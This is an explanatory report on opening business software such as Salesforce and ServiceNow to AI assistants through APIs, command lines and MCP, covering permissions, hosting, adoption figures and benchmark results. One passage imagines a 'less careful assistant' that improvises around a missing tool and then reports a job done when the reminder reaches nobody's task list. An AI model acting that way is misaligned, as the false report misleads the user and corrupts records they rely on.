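# Opening business software to AI assistants through APIs, command lines and the Model Context Protocol

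## How an AI assistant acts inside business software

Companies keep their working records in software they buy from other companies, such as customer databases, support ticketing systems, ledgers and staff directories. For a long time, people read and changed these records through screens, and other programs did so through connections that engineers wrote one at a time. Since late 2024, the vendors that sell this software have been opening it to AI assistants. An AI assistant is a product, such as Claude or ChatGPT, in which a language model carries out a person's request by calling other software. The assistant and the business software usually come from different companies, so the customer, meaning the organisation that pays for the software and keeps its records there, has to trust both.

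In an invented example of such a request, a sales manager at a firm that leases warehouse equipment asks an assistant on Monday 7 December 2026 to find the buyers whose contracts renew within 30 days and who have an open urgent support case, and to create a follow-up task for each. The firm keeps contracts and tasks in a customer database from one vendor, and support cases in a ticketing system from another. The database lists the firm's buyers as "companies", and this example does the same because "customer", in the sense used earlier, means the leasing firm itself.

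Each of the two products is a system of record, the application whose data the firm treats as correct when copies differ. If the manager's spreadsheet gives a renewal date of 3 January and the database gives 30 January, the firm bills by the database. A mistake in a chat window misleads whoever reads it, but the same mistake in a system of record ends up on invoices and in every other program that copies from it.

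A language model on its own only produces text, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining MCP*, so it cannot reach either system. Its training data almost certainly did not include the firm's contracts, and it has no login or network connection. It might explain to the manager how to run the search by hand, or list plausible companies that do not exist. To act, the model needs an application that turns some of its text into requests to other software.

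### The tool-call loop

A tool is one operation that an assistant can call. It has a name, a short description and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments it accepts. The full set of these descriptions is the tool catalogue. The application places the catalogue in the model's context window, the stretch of text that the model can read at one time, together with the manager's request and today's date. The work then goes like this:

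1. The model writes a request instead of an answer. It names the tool `search_companies` and fills in a start date of 7 December and an end date of 6 January. So far this is only text, in a format that the application recognises.
2. The application sends the request to the customer database. Ordinary software there checks that the manager may see these records, runs the query and returns 14 companies.
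3. The application adds the 14 companies to the context window as text and runs the model again. The model writes a second request, `search_cases`, for open urgent cases at those companies.
4. The ticketing system returns five cases. They belong to three companies, because one unlucky company has three of them.
5. The model writes three `create_task` requests. The database creates the tasks and returns their reference numbers.
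6. The model writes a reply to the manager that contains no tool request, and the application stops.

*MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a risk assessment of open-source servers, describes the same sequence in general terms. The model receives tool descriptions and picks a tool, a server runs it, and the model uses the result in its answer.

The model makes all the decisions in this loop, and ordinary code carries them out. The database will accept five `create_task` requests even if only three are needed, so a model that counts cases instead of companies leaves one company with three identical tasks. The model also has to match records across the two products, where the same buyer may appear as "Norden Freight" in one and "Norden Freight Ltd" in the other. In a conventional program, a developer decides in advance how the code will handle such matters. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) stress this difference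 in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, where they explain that by default the model decides which tool to call and when. They examined 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that only 37.2% stop for a person's approval before a tool runs. They sampled only public code repositories, so the share could be quite different among the large commercial assistants.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) reports that existing implementations put full schemas and full results into the context window, which leaves less space for the user's request and the model's own reasoning. This space is measured in text tokens, each a word or piece of a word, and model providers charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. If `search_companies` returns sixty fields for each of the 14 companies when the job needs only a name, an identifier and a date, the customer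 pays for the extra fields, and usually pays again each time the application runs the model with that result still in the window.

### One operation in three forms

An application can send a request like `create_task` to the database in several ways. The oldest of the three that matter here is the application programming interface, or API: a documented set of requests by which one program reads or changes data in another. Most established business software has one. Over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use, creating a task might look like this:

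```
POST /v1/tasks HTTP/1.1
Host: api.crm.example
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN_GOES_HERE
Content-Type: application/json

{"company_id": "C-1042", "title": "Call before renewal", "due": "2026-12-11"}
```

A command-line interface, or CLI, is a program that a person operates by typing commands. An assistant with access to a terminal can type them too:

```
crm tasks create --company C-1042 --title "Call before renewal" --due 2026-12-11
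```

The third form is a tool call under the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard by which software publishes a list of operations that any compatible assistant can call. Without its HTTP headers and some metadata, which the protocol's July 2026 version prescribes, the message reads:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "create_task",
            "arguments": {"company_id": "C-1042",
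                          "title": "Call before renewal",
                          "due": "2026-12-11"}}}
```

The content is identical, and in most products all three would run the same code. They differ in how the developer, model or application finds out that the operation exists. With an API, a developer reads the documentation and writes the connection beforehand, or a model that can run code does so on the spot. With a CLI, the model can read the program's help text. With MCP, the application requests the tool catalogue and receives it in a standard layout, so an assistant whose makers have never heard of this database can still create a task in it.

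The `Authorization` line in the first example carries an access token, which is unrelated to text tokens. An access token is a credential, a string of characters that lets a program call an API or an MCP server for a limited time. The vendor's systems issue it, commonly through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account in another without sharing a password. The CLI command also needs a credential, but the command-line program typically keeps it in a file or a key store and adds it when contacting the vendor. In a sensible design, the model writes the arguments and the surrounding software attaches the access token, so the token never reaches the model.

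### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP divides the work among three parts defined in its documentation. The host is the AI application, in this example the manager's assistant. It holds the conversation, runs the model and enforces consent. The server is the program that publishes operations and runs them; here the database vendor and the ticketing vendor each have one. The clients are small components inside the host, each of which communicates with exactly one server. People often call the whole assistant an "MCP client", and Majeed and colleagues also note this loose usage.

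A server can offer resources, prompts and skills as well as tools. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes tools as actions the assistant can take and resources as context it can pull in. The database's server might publish `create_task` as a tool and a list of its record types and fields as a resource. Prompts are ready-made templates for requests, such as standard wording for a weekly renewal review. Skills are written guidance for longer jobs, which the assistant loads only when it needs it. Claude has supported servers that supply skills since November 2026, in public beta.

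By design, a server should not see the whole conversation or the other servers. The ticketing vendor's server receives a search for urgent cases, but not the other things the manager typed that morning. This protection is limited because, although the host controls what passes between servers, the job requires some data to pass. The search in step 3 has to name the 14 companies, so the ticketing vendor receives a list from another vendor's database and could perhaps guess from the pattern of searches what the list is.

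Servers also differ in where they run. A local server runs on the user's own computer, where the host starts it and exchanges messages with it through the standard input and output that any command-line program has. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of assistants that staff install without approval, cites the official documentation's warning that a local server runs with the permissions of the user's account. It can potentially read any file that the user can. A remote server runs on machines operated by the vendor or someone else, and the host reaches it over HTTP. For most business software, a remote server is the natural choice because the records are already on the vendor's machines and the customer doesn't have to install or update anything.

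The manager sees all this as a connector, an entry in a list that someone switches on. Anthropic explains that in Claude's team and enterprise plans, an owner adds the connector for the organisation and each member then connects with their own account. The manager still needs a login, and possibly a paid plan, with the database vendor.

### Where MCP came from and who governs it

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers began work on MCP in the summer of 2024 at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explained that the protocol was needed because every new data source required its own custom implementation. Connecting ten assistants to a hundred products could require a thousand separate links, but only 110 implementations if each assistant and each product supports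 one shared protocol. The first release came with local servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few others. Business vendors had little use for the protocol until it began supporting remote servers in March 2025.

It is awkward for AI companies to build on a standard that a competitor owns. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while the protocol's maintainers keep control of its technical direction, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). The Stack reported that each of the eight top-tier members, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, paid $350,000 for influence over strategy and budget. Salesforce, SAP and Oracle, which sell some of the largest systems of record,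 are one tier down in the member list that the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) published at its launch. So the firms with the most to gain or lose from open access help fund the standard, but their fees give them no formal say over the protocol itself. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, moved back from December 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol roadmap.

### How widely people use it

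The usual measure of MCP adoption is downloads of the software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries developers use to build MCP clients and servers. Monthly downloads were 97 million in December 2025 and close to half a billion by late July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million for the 30 days to 23 November. The July and November counts cover slightly different sets of programming languages, but this hardly matters when the growth is so large.

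A more important problem is that downloads are a poor measure of use. The count includes repeated downloads of the same library by automated build systems, but excludes employees who switch on a connector that runs on a vendor's machines. It also doesn't show how many people made a request, which software they made it in, or whether the work was done correctly.

Directories indicate how many MCP servers are available. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counted over 950 servers in Claude's directory in July and said that millions of people use them daily. The live listing, Anthropic's *Connectors and plugins*, has since reached 1,227. Some vendors have several entries; WeInc, a website builder, has at least four. According to Anthropic's *Connectors directory*, its staff review verified connectors, while community connectors only have to pass automated checks. Public directories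 elsewhere list more than 20,000 servers, and Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* notes that they leave out servers companies build for internal use.

Most listed servers probably get little traffic. *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, from the little-known tracking site AgentMarketIndex, gives install counts for 24,806 of 78,140 listings. Ten of those listings account for about 65% of the measured installs. The site's figures deserve some caution.

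Counts of actual calls are scarcer and more informative. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August, but did not give the January level. One request often produces several calls (the sales manager's produces five), so call counts overstate the number of requests.

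Programmers account for much of the measured activity. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covered 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development made up 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Over the same period, tools that change something, rather than only read it, grew from 27% to 65% of usage. The study measures usage by downloads, so it probably misses much of the activity on remote servers, where most business connectors run. A vendor can directly measure how much of its own software's use comes from AI assistants. Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, said that assistants now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

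## Deciding what to open to outside assistants

The assistant in the sales manager's example can create tasks only because the database vendor published an operation for creating them. Vendors rarely publish operations for everything users can do on screen. Before building a server, a vendor has to decide whether assistants may change records or only read them, and whether to give them plain records or finished workflows. It also has to choose between live queries and bulk copies, and decide who runs the server and which assistants may connect. The decision about changing records comes first because much of the rest depends on it. A vendor that allows only reading can put off most of the work on workflows and approvals.

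Salesforce, whose main product is a customer database, has documented its choices in unusual detail. On 15 April 2026 it introduced Headless 360, its name for the interfaces that let programs and assistants use its products without the screens (Salesforce, 2026). The launch brought more than 60 new MCP tools and more than 30 coding skills, by Salesforce's count. Most of these were for developers who customise Salesforce with coding assistants such as Claude Code, and did little for someone like the sales manager. *What Salesforce Headless 360 Means For Developers* (Winkelmeyer, 2026) distinguishes between developers and business users like her, and also counts more than 4,000 existing APIs and 220 CLI commands. Salesforce often offers all three kinds of interface because, as its executive Jayesh Govindarjan told VentureBeat, it is "not at all sure" that MCP will remain the standard.

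### Reading and writing

Salesforce runs four MCP servers for ordinary records, which it calls SObjects. SObject Reads can look up, search and query records but not change them. SObject Mutations can also create and update records. SObject Deletes can delete them, and SObject All can do all of these. All four servers stay off until the customer's administrator enables them.

Salesforce's *SObject Reads* recommends that customers start with read-only access, which is enough for summaries, reports and meeting preparation and suits companies that require a person to review every change to their data. Belmont (2026), in *Salesforce Hosted MCP Servers Are Now Generally Available*, calls the read-only server "risk-free" when a customer tries it in a sandbox, a separate copy for testing. That would be too strong a claim in production, because a single query can put a long list of buyers into an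 assistant that another company operates, and nobody can take it back.

If an assistant can only read data, someone still has to act on what it finds. The sales manager would get a list of three companies and then type three tasks by hand. Salesforce's *SObject All MCP Server* argues instead that companies gain the most productivity by giving the assistant the same access as its user and trusting that user to prompt it sensibly. Salesforce's permissions still apply, so an assistant can't delete a record that its user couldn't delete. But companies set those permissions with human habits in mind. A manager may have the right to edit 10,000 contacts but would never edit them all in one afternoon. Keenan (2026) also warns in *Rohan Kumar Interview* that assistants can exploit badly set permissions "at machine speed".

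Salesforce's *SObject Mutations* presents letting an assistant create and update records but not delete them as a natural middle ground. This is a slightly odd place to draw the line, because a wrong update could be harder to reverse than a deletion unless the customer keeps a history of the changed field. A deleted record goes to the Recycle Bin, where an administrator has time to recover it, but an overwritten renewal date doesn't go there. Separating permission to create from permission to update would often make more sense, since an unwanted new task is easy to notice and remove.

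The newer Headless 360 MCP Server, which entered beta in July, is meant to cover all of Salesforce. A separate tool for each of Salesforce's thousands of features would overwhelm the model, so the server has only four, which Salesforce's *Announcing the Headless 360 MCP Server Beta* (2026) describes. `discover` searches an index of operations, `describe` returns the specification of one, `dispatch` runs it, and `dispatch_readonly` can only retrieve information. This keeps the tool catalogue small, but the schema in Salesforce's *Headless 360 MCP Server (Beta)* shows that `dispatch` accepts every kind of request, from creating a record to deleting one. If the manager tells the assistant to stop asking for approval each time it uses `dispatch`, that consent covers far more than follow-up tasks.

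### Plain records or finished workflows

With plain record tools, an assistant can answer requests that nobody planned for, but the model has to infer what the company's fields mean and which rules apply to them. A workflow is narrower because the assistant supplies a few inputs and ordinary software carries out a process the company has already agreed on.

Suppose, for example, that the leasing firm requires a director's approval for any discount above 15%. An assistant with record tools could write 25% into the discount field, and whether the database stops it depends on where the firm put the rule. Winkelmeyer explains that validation rules, triggers and approval chains apply to API, MCP and CLI requests alike, but that companies can no longer rely on constraints in the screens. If the 15% limit exists only as a drop-down menu on a form, it won't apply to the assistant's change. Salesforce's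 *Flows* describes the workflow version, in which the assistant submits the record for approval and notifies the manager without needing to know how the approval process works.

Customers can turn several kinds of existing logic into tools. Three of them cover most cases:

- A flow is a process that an administrator assembles from steps in a visual editor. Salesforce accepts only "autolaunched" flows, which run from start to finish without a person. It excludes scheduled flows and screen flows, which stop to ask the user questions. A firm that built its renewal process as a series of questions for the salesperson would have to rebuild it.
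- An invocable action is a piece of code in Apex, Salesforce's programming language, that a developer has marked as callable. It suits complicated calculations and jobs where speed matters.
- The API Catalog is a registry of individual API requests. Salesforce's *APIs from API Catalog* gives the example of a tool that retrieves a buyer's outstanding balance without opening billing records in general. An administrator can fix some of the arguments so that the assistant cannot change them. The catalogue does not yet contain every Salesforce API.

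Salesforce's *General Best Practices* warns against tools so small that they work only in a set order, which the model doesn't know. It also warns against tools that do too much, such as one that creates a sales lead, scores it and assigns it to a salesperson. Yet the guidance on flows recommends a tool that assigns a lead, creates a task and sends an introductory email in a single step. The two pieces of advice conflict less if the choice depends on whether anybody would want to stop partway. Bundling is safer where the company has fixed every step in advance, because the model has little to decide.

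For most business software, a sensible default is probably to let the assistant query any records the user has permission to see, but to require a predefined workflow for any change that involves money, an approval or a message to a buyer. The customer has to do some preparation first, because somebody has to find the rules that exist only in forms or in people's heads.

### Live queries or bulk copies

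A live query returns the current record and applies the user's current permissions. If a colleague moved a renewal date this morning, the sales manager sees the new date. Salesforce advises assistants to put a filter and a limit on every query, partly to avoid timeouts on large tables. A filter and a limit suit a request whose final result is 14 companies.

A question such as which equipment models have caused the most urgent cases in five years may depend on hundreds of thousands of records, too many to fit in a context window. The vendor can do the counting on its own machines and return a few rows, or the customer can export the records to a data warehouse and let the assistant query that. An export allows heavier analysis and puts no load on the system of record. But the copy starts to go out of date immediately, and someone who lost access to the original yesterday may still be able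 to read it. Contracts and usage fees can also rule out an export that is technically easy.

Rohan Kumar, Salesforce's chief platform and engineering officer, told Keenan that assistants become expensive when they have to make sense of poorly organised data each time. Kumar was promoting Data 360, Salesforce's product for combining and organising data from many sources, but his argument is reasonable. A smaller remedy is a named query, which Salesforce's *Security Best Practices* recommends for giving an assistant one specific part of the data. The administrator writes the query once, and the assistant fills in values such as the two dates.

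### Who runs the server

Salesforce runs its standard servers, as it does its APIs, so it can update a server when the underlying product changes. Its Data 360 MCP Server, however, began as an open-source preview that developers ran on their own computers, with a hosted version to follow, according to daily.dev's *Introducing the Data 360 MCP Server Developer Preview*. A customer that runs its own server can inspect the code, choose when to update it and add operations that the vendor left out.

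Salesforce discourages customers from building their own server around its APIs, arguing that this bypasses security controls, loses the record of individual requests and creates maintenance work. The security claim seems overstated, because Winkelmeyer says Salesforce enforces the same permissions on every API call. A customer's own server weakens those permissions mainly when it logs in through one powerful account for all users, which is a tempting shortcut. The maintenance argument is stronger. The best reason for a customer to run its own server is that the vendor has none, or that the vendor's server lacks something important.

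As a compromise, the vendor can run the server and let the customer choose the tools. Salesforce's *Custom MCP Servers* recommends a separate server for each role, since models struggle to pick the right tool from more than a few dozen. A sales representative's server might read and write records and log meeting notes, while a reporting server might only read them. Each server has its own address, so the administrator can give different teams different tools.

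### Which assistants may connect

Any assistant that supports MCP can connect to Salesforce's servers if the customer's administrator has registered it. Salesforce (2026) strongly recommends a separate registration for each assistant, so that the customer can control and audit Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor individually. The administrator can also limit each registration to certain groups of staff. Leaving the choice of assistants to the customer seems right, because the customer has the contract with the assistant's maker and suffers the consequences if the records leak.

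Salesforce requires every user to log in personally and has no plans to let a program connect without a person or through a shared account. However, Belmont's setup instructions include permission to renew an access token without a fresh login, so a connection always belongs to a named user but may stay active while that user is away.

A vendor can admit all assistants and still favour one. In August, Salesforce (2026) and Anthropic announced a plugin for Claude with 37 ready-made sales skills, such as meeting preparation and pipeline review. The plugin sends actions through Salesforce so that the customer's business rules apply. Anthropic's *Salesforce in Claude* dates the beta to 15 September and says that Claude updates Salesforce once the seller approves. A sales team would otherwise spend weeks writing and testing such skills itself. The French trade publication LeMagIT objected in *Dreamforce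 2026* (2026) that Salesforce's packaged interfaces lead to a form of lock-in. A team that builds its routine around these skills would have to do some work before moving to another assistant, even though the records remain open to both.

### What Salesforce announced and what customers could use

The April announcement included the line "Everything on Salesforce is now an API, MCP tool, or CLI command", but the text limited this to the capabilities that assistants "need most". The hosted servers for business users, which began as a pilot in spring 2025, were still in beta at the time. They became generally available on 29 April 2026 to customers on the Enterprise Edition and above. In May, Winkelmeyer described the tools for building software as mature, but said that those for everyday business use supported "straightforward use cases".

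In July, Salesforce released a beta of the server that comes closest to its April promise. Salesforce announced it with roughly 100 skills, and its documentation mentions dozens of operations, mostly for administrators, such as creating users and assigning permissions. Salesforce had also built an internal program to scan its setup pages for features without an API and generate one, so some features still had no API three months after the company promised "everything".

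On 19 August, Salesforce (2026) announced that it was extending Headless 360 to every "cloud", its term for a product line such as sales, service, marketing or commerce. Much of this was already in use. The marketing server had reached general release in June, as had the MCP client that lets Slackbot, the assistant in Salesforce's chat product Slack, call other companies' software. The main new release was the Data 360 server, which gives access to nearly 200 APIs. The Headless 360 server remained in open beta, as did the Experience Layer, which displays forms and cards inside other applications. Salesforce described scheduling and support workflows for the service products but did not give their release status.

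Keenan compared Salesforce's April promises with the August list and counted six components in general release, two in beta and two "shipping". He is a paid adviser to Salesforce, though his count matches the company's own list. He rated Salesforce highly for delivery, which is fair for four months' work. But a component in general release can still lack the operation a customer needs.

The product names have kept changing. In September Salesforce launched AIforce, which Millward (2026) describes in *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* as a layer connecting company data and workflows to AI tools. By early December the product page had become Salesforce's *Headless Toolkit*, which still promises "every capability". Buyers will learn more from a list of operations and their release status than from these names.

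### How other vendors have decided

ServiceNow, which sells software for IT help desks and other internal services, lets customers open what they have already built to outside assistants. An administrator can publish subflows, which are reusable parts of an automated process, and custom API requests. The requests must use the HTTP methods GET, POST or PUT, which conventionally read, create and replace data, and can't use DELETE. This doesn't prevent all deletions, because a developer can write a custom POST request that deletes something.

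Visma, a European vendor of accounting and payroll software, lets customers assemble a named server from individual tools. The examples in Visma's *My MCP Servers* include sending a Slack message and creating a contact in HubSpot, so one server can act in several vendors' products. The server's creator can keep it private or share it with some or all of the team. Glean, which sells search across a company's applications, advises customers in *MCP server best practices* to build each server around a job instead of an application. The servers both companies describe resemble Salesforce's custom servers, which are small sets of tools chosen for a purpose.

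| Offering | Interface | Read or write | Who hosts it | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce SObject servers | MCP | Read only, create and update, delete, or everything | Salesforce | General release since April 2026 |
| Salesforce custom servers | MCP | Depends on the chosen tools | Salesforce | General release since April 2026 |
| Salesforce Headless 360 server | MCP | Both, with a separate read-only tool | Salesforce | Open beta since July 2026 |
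| Salesforce CLI | Command line | Both | The user's own computer | Released, with weekly updates |
| ServiceNow custom requests | MCP | Read, create and replace | The customer's ServiceNow instance | Requests that pass eligibility checks |
| Visma servers | MCP | Depends on the chosen tools | Visma | Servers that the customer has made active |
| Glean servers | MCP | Reading, with optional write tools | Glean | A default server, plus any the customer creates |

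### The sales manager's request, operation by operation

Suppose the leasing firm uses Salesforce as its customer database and ServiceNow as its ticketing system. The assistant first needs `getObjectSchema` to find which field holds the renewal date. It then needs `soqlQuery` to find contracts that renew between 7 December and 6 January, and `createSobjectRecord` to create the tasks. SObject Mutations provides all three. In ServiceNow, the assistant needs to search for open urgent cases by company, and the firm's administrator may have to publish that search as a subflow or custom request.

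SObject Mutations also includes `updateSobjectRecord`, which this job doesn't need and which could change the renewal dates. A custom server could offer just a named query for contracts that renew between two dates and a flow that creates a renewal task only if the company doesn't already have one. Then, if the model mistakenly requested a task for each of the five cases instead of each of the three companies, the flow would still create only three.

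The database vendor has good reasons to withhold deletion, changes to contract terms and any export of the full list of buyers. The ticketing vendor might return the number and urgency of a company's cases but not their text, which can contain private details. Other omissions look accidental. According to Salesforce's documentation, the SObject Reads server has a tool for identifying the user, but the SObject Mutations server does not. If the manager asks about "my" buyers through SObject Mutations, the assistant has to ask for the manager's name or guess it, and two employees may have the same name.

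Now suppose nobody has published the case search, and the assistant can only fetch a case by its number. A careful assistant stops, lists the 14 companies, explains that it cannot search their cases and asks the manager for the case numbers. CX Today's *Salesforce Expands Headless 360 to Enable Agentic CX* describes such gaps as handing the task back to an employee. The manager loses some time, but the records are still correct.

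A less careful assistant improvises. It might create tasks for all 14 companies to be safe. It might search the notes in the customer database for the word "urgent" and find a complaint that the firm resolved in October. If the missing operation is task creation, it might write "call before renewal" in each company's description field and report that the job is done, even though the reminder appears on nobody's task list. Every request in these examples succeeds, so nothing unusual appears in the vendor's error logs.

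Tools that search for operations could make this worse. `discover` returns up to ten candidates by default, ranked by how well they match the request, and a similarity search usually returns something even when the right operation doesn't exist. The model then has to detect that the best match is wrong. A vendor that withholds an operation can help by saying so in the server's descriptions and telling the assistant where a person can do the job. Otherwise, an assistant that can also control a web browser may open the vendor's website and click through the screens.

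## Choosing between an API, a command line, MCP and the browser

An assistant can use business software through its API, a command line (CLI), MCP or the vendor's screens in a browser. Any of the four could create the sales manager's follow-up tasks, but they differ in how much the model has to know and how much the vendor has to build. Since early 2026, many developers have argued that CLIs are cheaper and more reliable than MCP. Most of the evidence they cite comes from short tests on blogs, but three research papers from 2026 examine the question more carefully.

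### What each route asks of the model and the vendor

With an API, the model has to know which request does the job and write it correctly, down to the format of the dates. If the results come in pages of 100 records, it has to notice and request the next page. The assistant also needs somewhere to run code, or a tool that sends HTTP requests. The vendor may have nothing to build, since the API usually exists already, but documentation written for people can be a poor guide for a model. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested assistants with and without official documentation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the documentation lowered the success rate on ServiceNow from 73.6% to 67.3%. ServiceNow's pages mostly describe the screens or list every API feature without recommending one. On ERPNext, an open-source business system whose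 documentation has a page for each type of record, the success rate rose from 67.6% to 72.3%. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with or without the documentation.

With a CLI, the vendor writes a program that handles logins, paging and retries, so the model only has to type a short command. Models have already learned popular CLIs, such as GitHub's `gh`, from their training data. Jeremy Daer of 37signals, which makes the project-management product Basecamp, argued in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that cheap models can succeed with a CLI at tasks that require expensive models with a raw API. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) partly supports this. In its tests on Android phone tasks, four purpose-built commands raised the success rate of GPT-5.3 Codex, the weakest model, by 12 to 14 percentage points, but changed the other models' results by 1.4 points at most. The advantage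 may therefore fade as cheap models improve. Somebody must also install and update the CLI, and an office worker's chat assistant may have no terminal to run it in.

MCP requires the least prior knowledge, but the model can do only what someone has built a tool for. The vendor has to build the server and usually run it too.

The vendor doesn't have to build anything for an assistant that uses the browser. The model reads a screenshot or a text outline of the page, then chooses where to click and what to type. In principle it can do whatever its user can do. 37signals' *Bring your AI agents to Basecamp* describes assistants that used only a browser to sign up for Basecamp and introduce themselves in its chat room. They were so slow that the company doubted anyone would wait for them. 37signals' co-owner and chief technology officer, David Heinemeier Hansson, announced reworked APIs, full CLIs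 and skills for using them as an alternative to the browser.

A CLI and an MCP server normally both call the API, so an operation missing from the API is usually missing from them too, and the assistant has to use the browser.

### The cost of sending the tool catalogue

Critics of MCP first objected to the tool catalogue, which the application has to resend every time it runs the model because the model retains nothing between runs. An assistant with a terminal needs a description of only the terminal, however many programs it uses.

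Some invented numbers show how this adds up. Suppose an MCP server publishes 44 tools, each description takes 250 text tokens, and the assistant runs the model 20 times to finish a job:

- The catalogue takes 44 × 250 = 11,000 text tokens per run, or 220,000 over the whole job.
- Many model providers store repeated text and charge less for it, which is known as caching. If repeats cost a tenth of the normal price, the job costs as much as 11,000 + (19 × 1,100) = 31,900 text tokens at full price.

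At $3 per million text tokens, the catalogue would add 66 cents to the job without caching and about 10 cents with it. Even with caching, the catalogue's 11,000 text tokens still occupy the context window on every run. The sales manager's request needs only four runs of the model, so the same catalogue would cost as much as 44,000 text tokens without caching, or 14,300 with it.

Real tool descriptions vary widely in length. Willison (2025) reported that the 93 tools in GitHub's MCP server took 55,000 text tokens, or nearly 600 each, while `gh` took almost none because models could already use it. Checkly's *CLIs are more token-efficient than MCP. Or are they?* reports that the 48 tools for Playwright, a program for controlling browsers, took 5,900 text tokens, or about 120 each.

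The best-documented of the blog tests is Scalekit's *MCP is up to 32× more expensive than CLI* (2026). Scalekit gave Claude Sonnet 4 five read-only tasks on GitHub and ran each five times per interface. To find out which programming language a project used, the assistant needed 1,365 text tokens with the CLI and 44,026 with MCP, about 32 times as many. On the other four tasks, it needed 4 to 20 times as many with MCP. MCP added at least 28,000 text tokens to every task, most of them for the descriptions of 43 tools. The ratio was highest for the language question mainly because that task needed so few tokens with the CLI.

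Scalekit's other results need some care. Seven of the 25 MCP runs failed, all because the connection to GitHub's server timed out before the model could do anything. This is a real drawback of relying on a remote server, but it doesn't show that models use MCP badly. Scalekit also estimates that 10,000 operations a month would cost $3.20 with the CLI and $55.20 with MCP. These estimates don't match its own prices, at which 10,000 runs of even the lightest MCP task would cost about $970. The company sells software that sits between assistants and MCP servers and trims the catalogue, so it has a reason to stress both the cost of MCP and the need for it.

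MindStudio's *MCP Servers Use 35x More Tokens Than CLI Tools* reports the most striking figure in the dispute, a 35-fold difference in text tokens, from a test that "someone ran". It doesn't name the tester, the model or the tasks. It also gives MCP's reliability as 72% and attributes this to the difficulty of the tasks. Scalekit's test produced the same 72%, and if the number comes from that test, the explanation is wrong. The 35-fold figure is a practitioner's result from unknown conditions, so it is not a sound basis for planning a budget.

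Newer assistants have removed part of the problem. Claude Code now keeps only tool names in the context window and loads a description when the model needs it, which is one of several ways to use less context. Checkly gave Claude Code the same small shopping task three times with Playwright's MCP server and three times with its CLI. The MCP sessions ended at 48,000 to 50,000 text tokens and the CLI sessions at 45,000 to 48,000. The test was tiny, and similar results are to be expected because Playwright's CLI calls the same tools as its MCP server. Some tests favour MCP. Descope, which sells login software, cites one by Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, in which successful CLI runs often used more text tokens because the model spent extra steps browsing commands and interpreting output.

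### Missing tools and narrow tools

Bechard and colleagues ran the largest of the three research comparisons and the only one on business software. All eight authors work at ServiceNow, which sells one of the three platforms they tested and would benefit if customers saw its API as sufficient. They have published their tasks and code for others to check.

The benchmark has 729 tasks: 330 on ServiceNow, 192 on GitLab (which hosts software projects) and 207 on ERPNext. Typical tasks are creating a support incident, filtering a list or ordering an iPad from the company catalogue. Four models attempted every task in three ways: with a set of MCP tools, with a browser, and with a terminal from which they could call the platform's API. Two of the models also tried a single tool that can send any API request. A program then checked the platform for the right result or compared the assistant's answer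 with the platform's data.

| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Terminal | One generic API tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 73.5%, $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 79.2%, $0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | Not tested |

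Each cell gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per attempt. The models completed about as many tasks through the terminal as through the browser, for much less money, and far more than through the MCP tools. Attempts through MCP cost little with the two Claude models, but many failed, which raised the cost per completed task. With Sonnet, each completed task cost about $1.55 through the MCP tools and $0.77 through the terminal.

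The study compares direct use of an API with use of particular MCP servers. It does not show how well vendor CLIs work, because the assistants had none. In the ServiceNow runs with Sonnet, 97.3% of the terminal commands used `curl`, a general program for sending web requests, to call the API.

Those servers explain most of the result. Independent developers wrote all three, and Bechard and colleagues used them unmodified. The ServiceNow server had 83 tools, but assistants using it completed only 11.5% to 18.5% of the tasks. It lacked tools for jobs such as ordering from the catalogue and reading a dashboard chart, which made 210 of the 330 tasks impossible. GitLab's server had 81 tools, and assistants using it completed 45% to 49% of tasks. The ERPNext server had only seven, but they could create, read and update any type of record. Assistants using it completed 56% to 69% of tasks, not far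 below the 68% to 77% they completed using the terminal.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers looked separately at the 444 tasks that all three routes could in principle handle. The terminal's lead over the MCP tools fell from 35–40 points to 15–22. Much of the remaining lead came from MCP tools that were too narrow. For example, a tool for creating an incident might accept only a handful of the dozens of fields the API accepts, so the assistant can't complete a task that requires one of the others.

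In the most informative test, reported in an appendix, the researchers replaced the terminal with a single tool, `api_call`. The model fills in the HTTP method, address, search terms and content of a request, and the tool attaches the login. With only this tool, Sonnet completed 73.5% of the tasks and Opus 79.2%, slightly more than each did with a terminal, at about a fifth to a quarter of the cost. The researchers did not serve the tool through MCP, but a vendor easily could. Salesforce's `dispatch` is already very similar.

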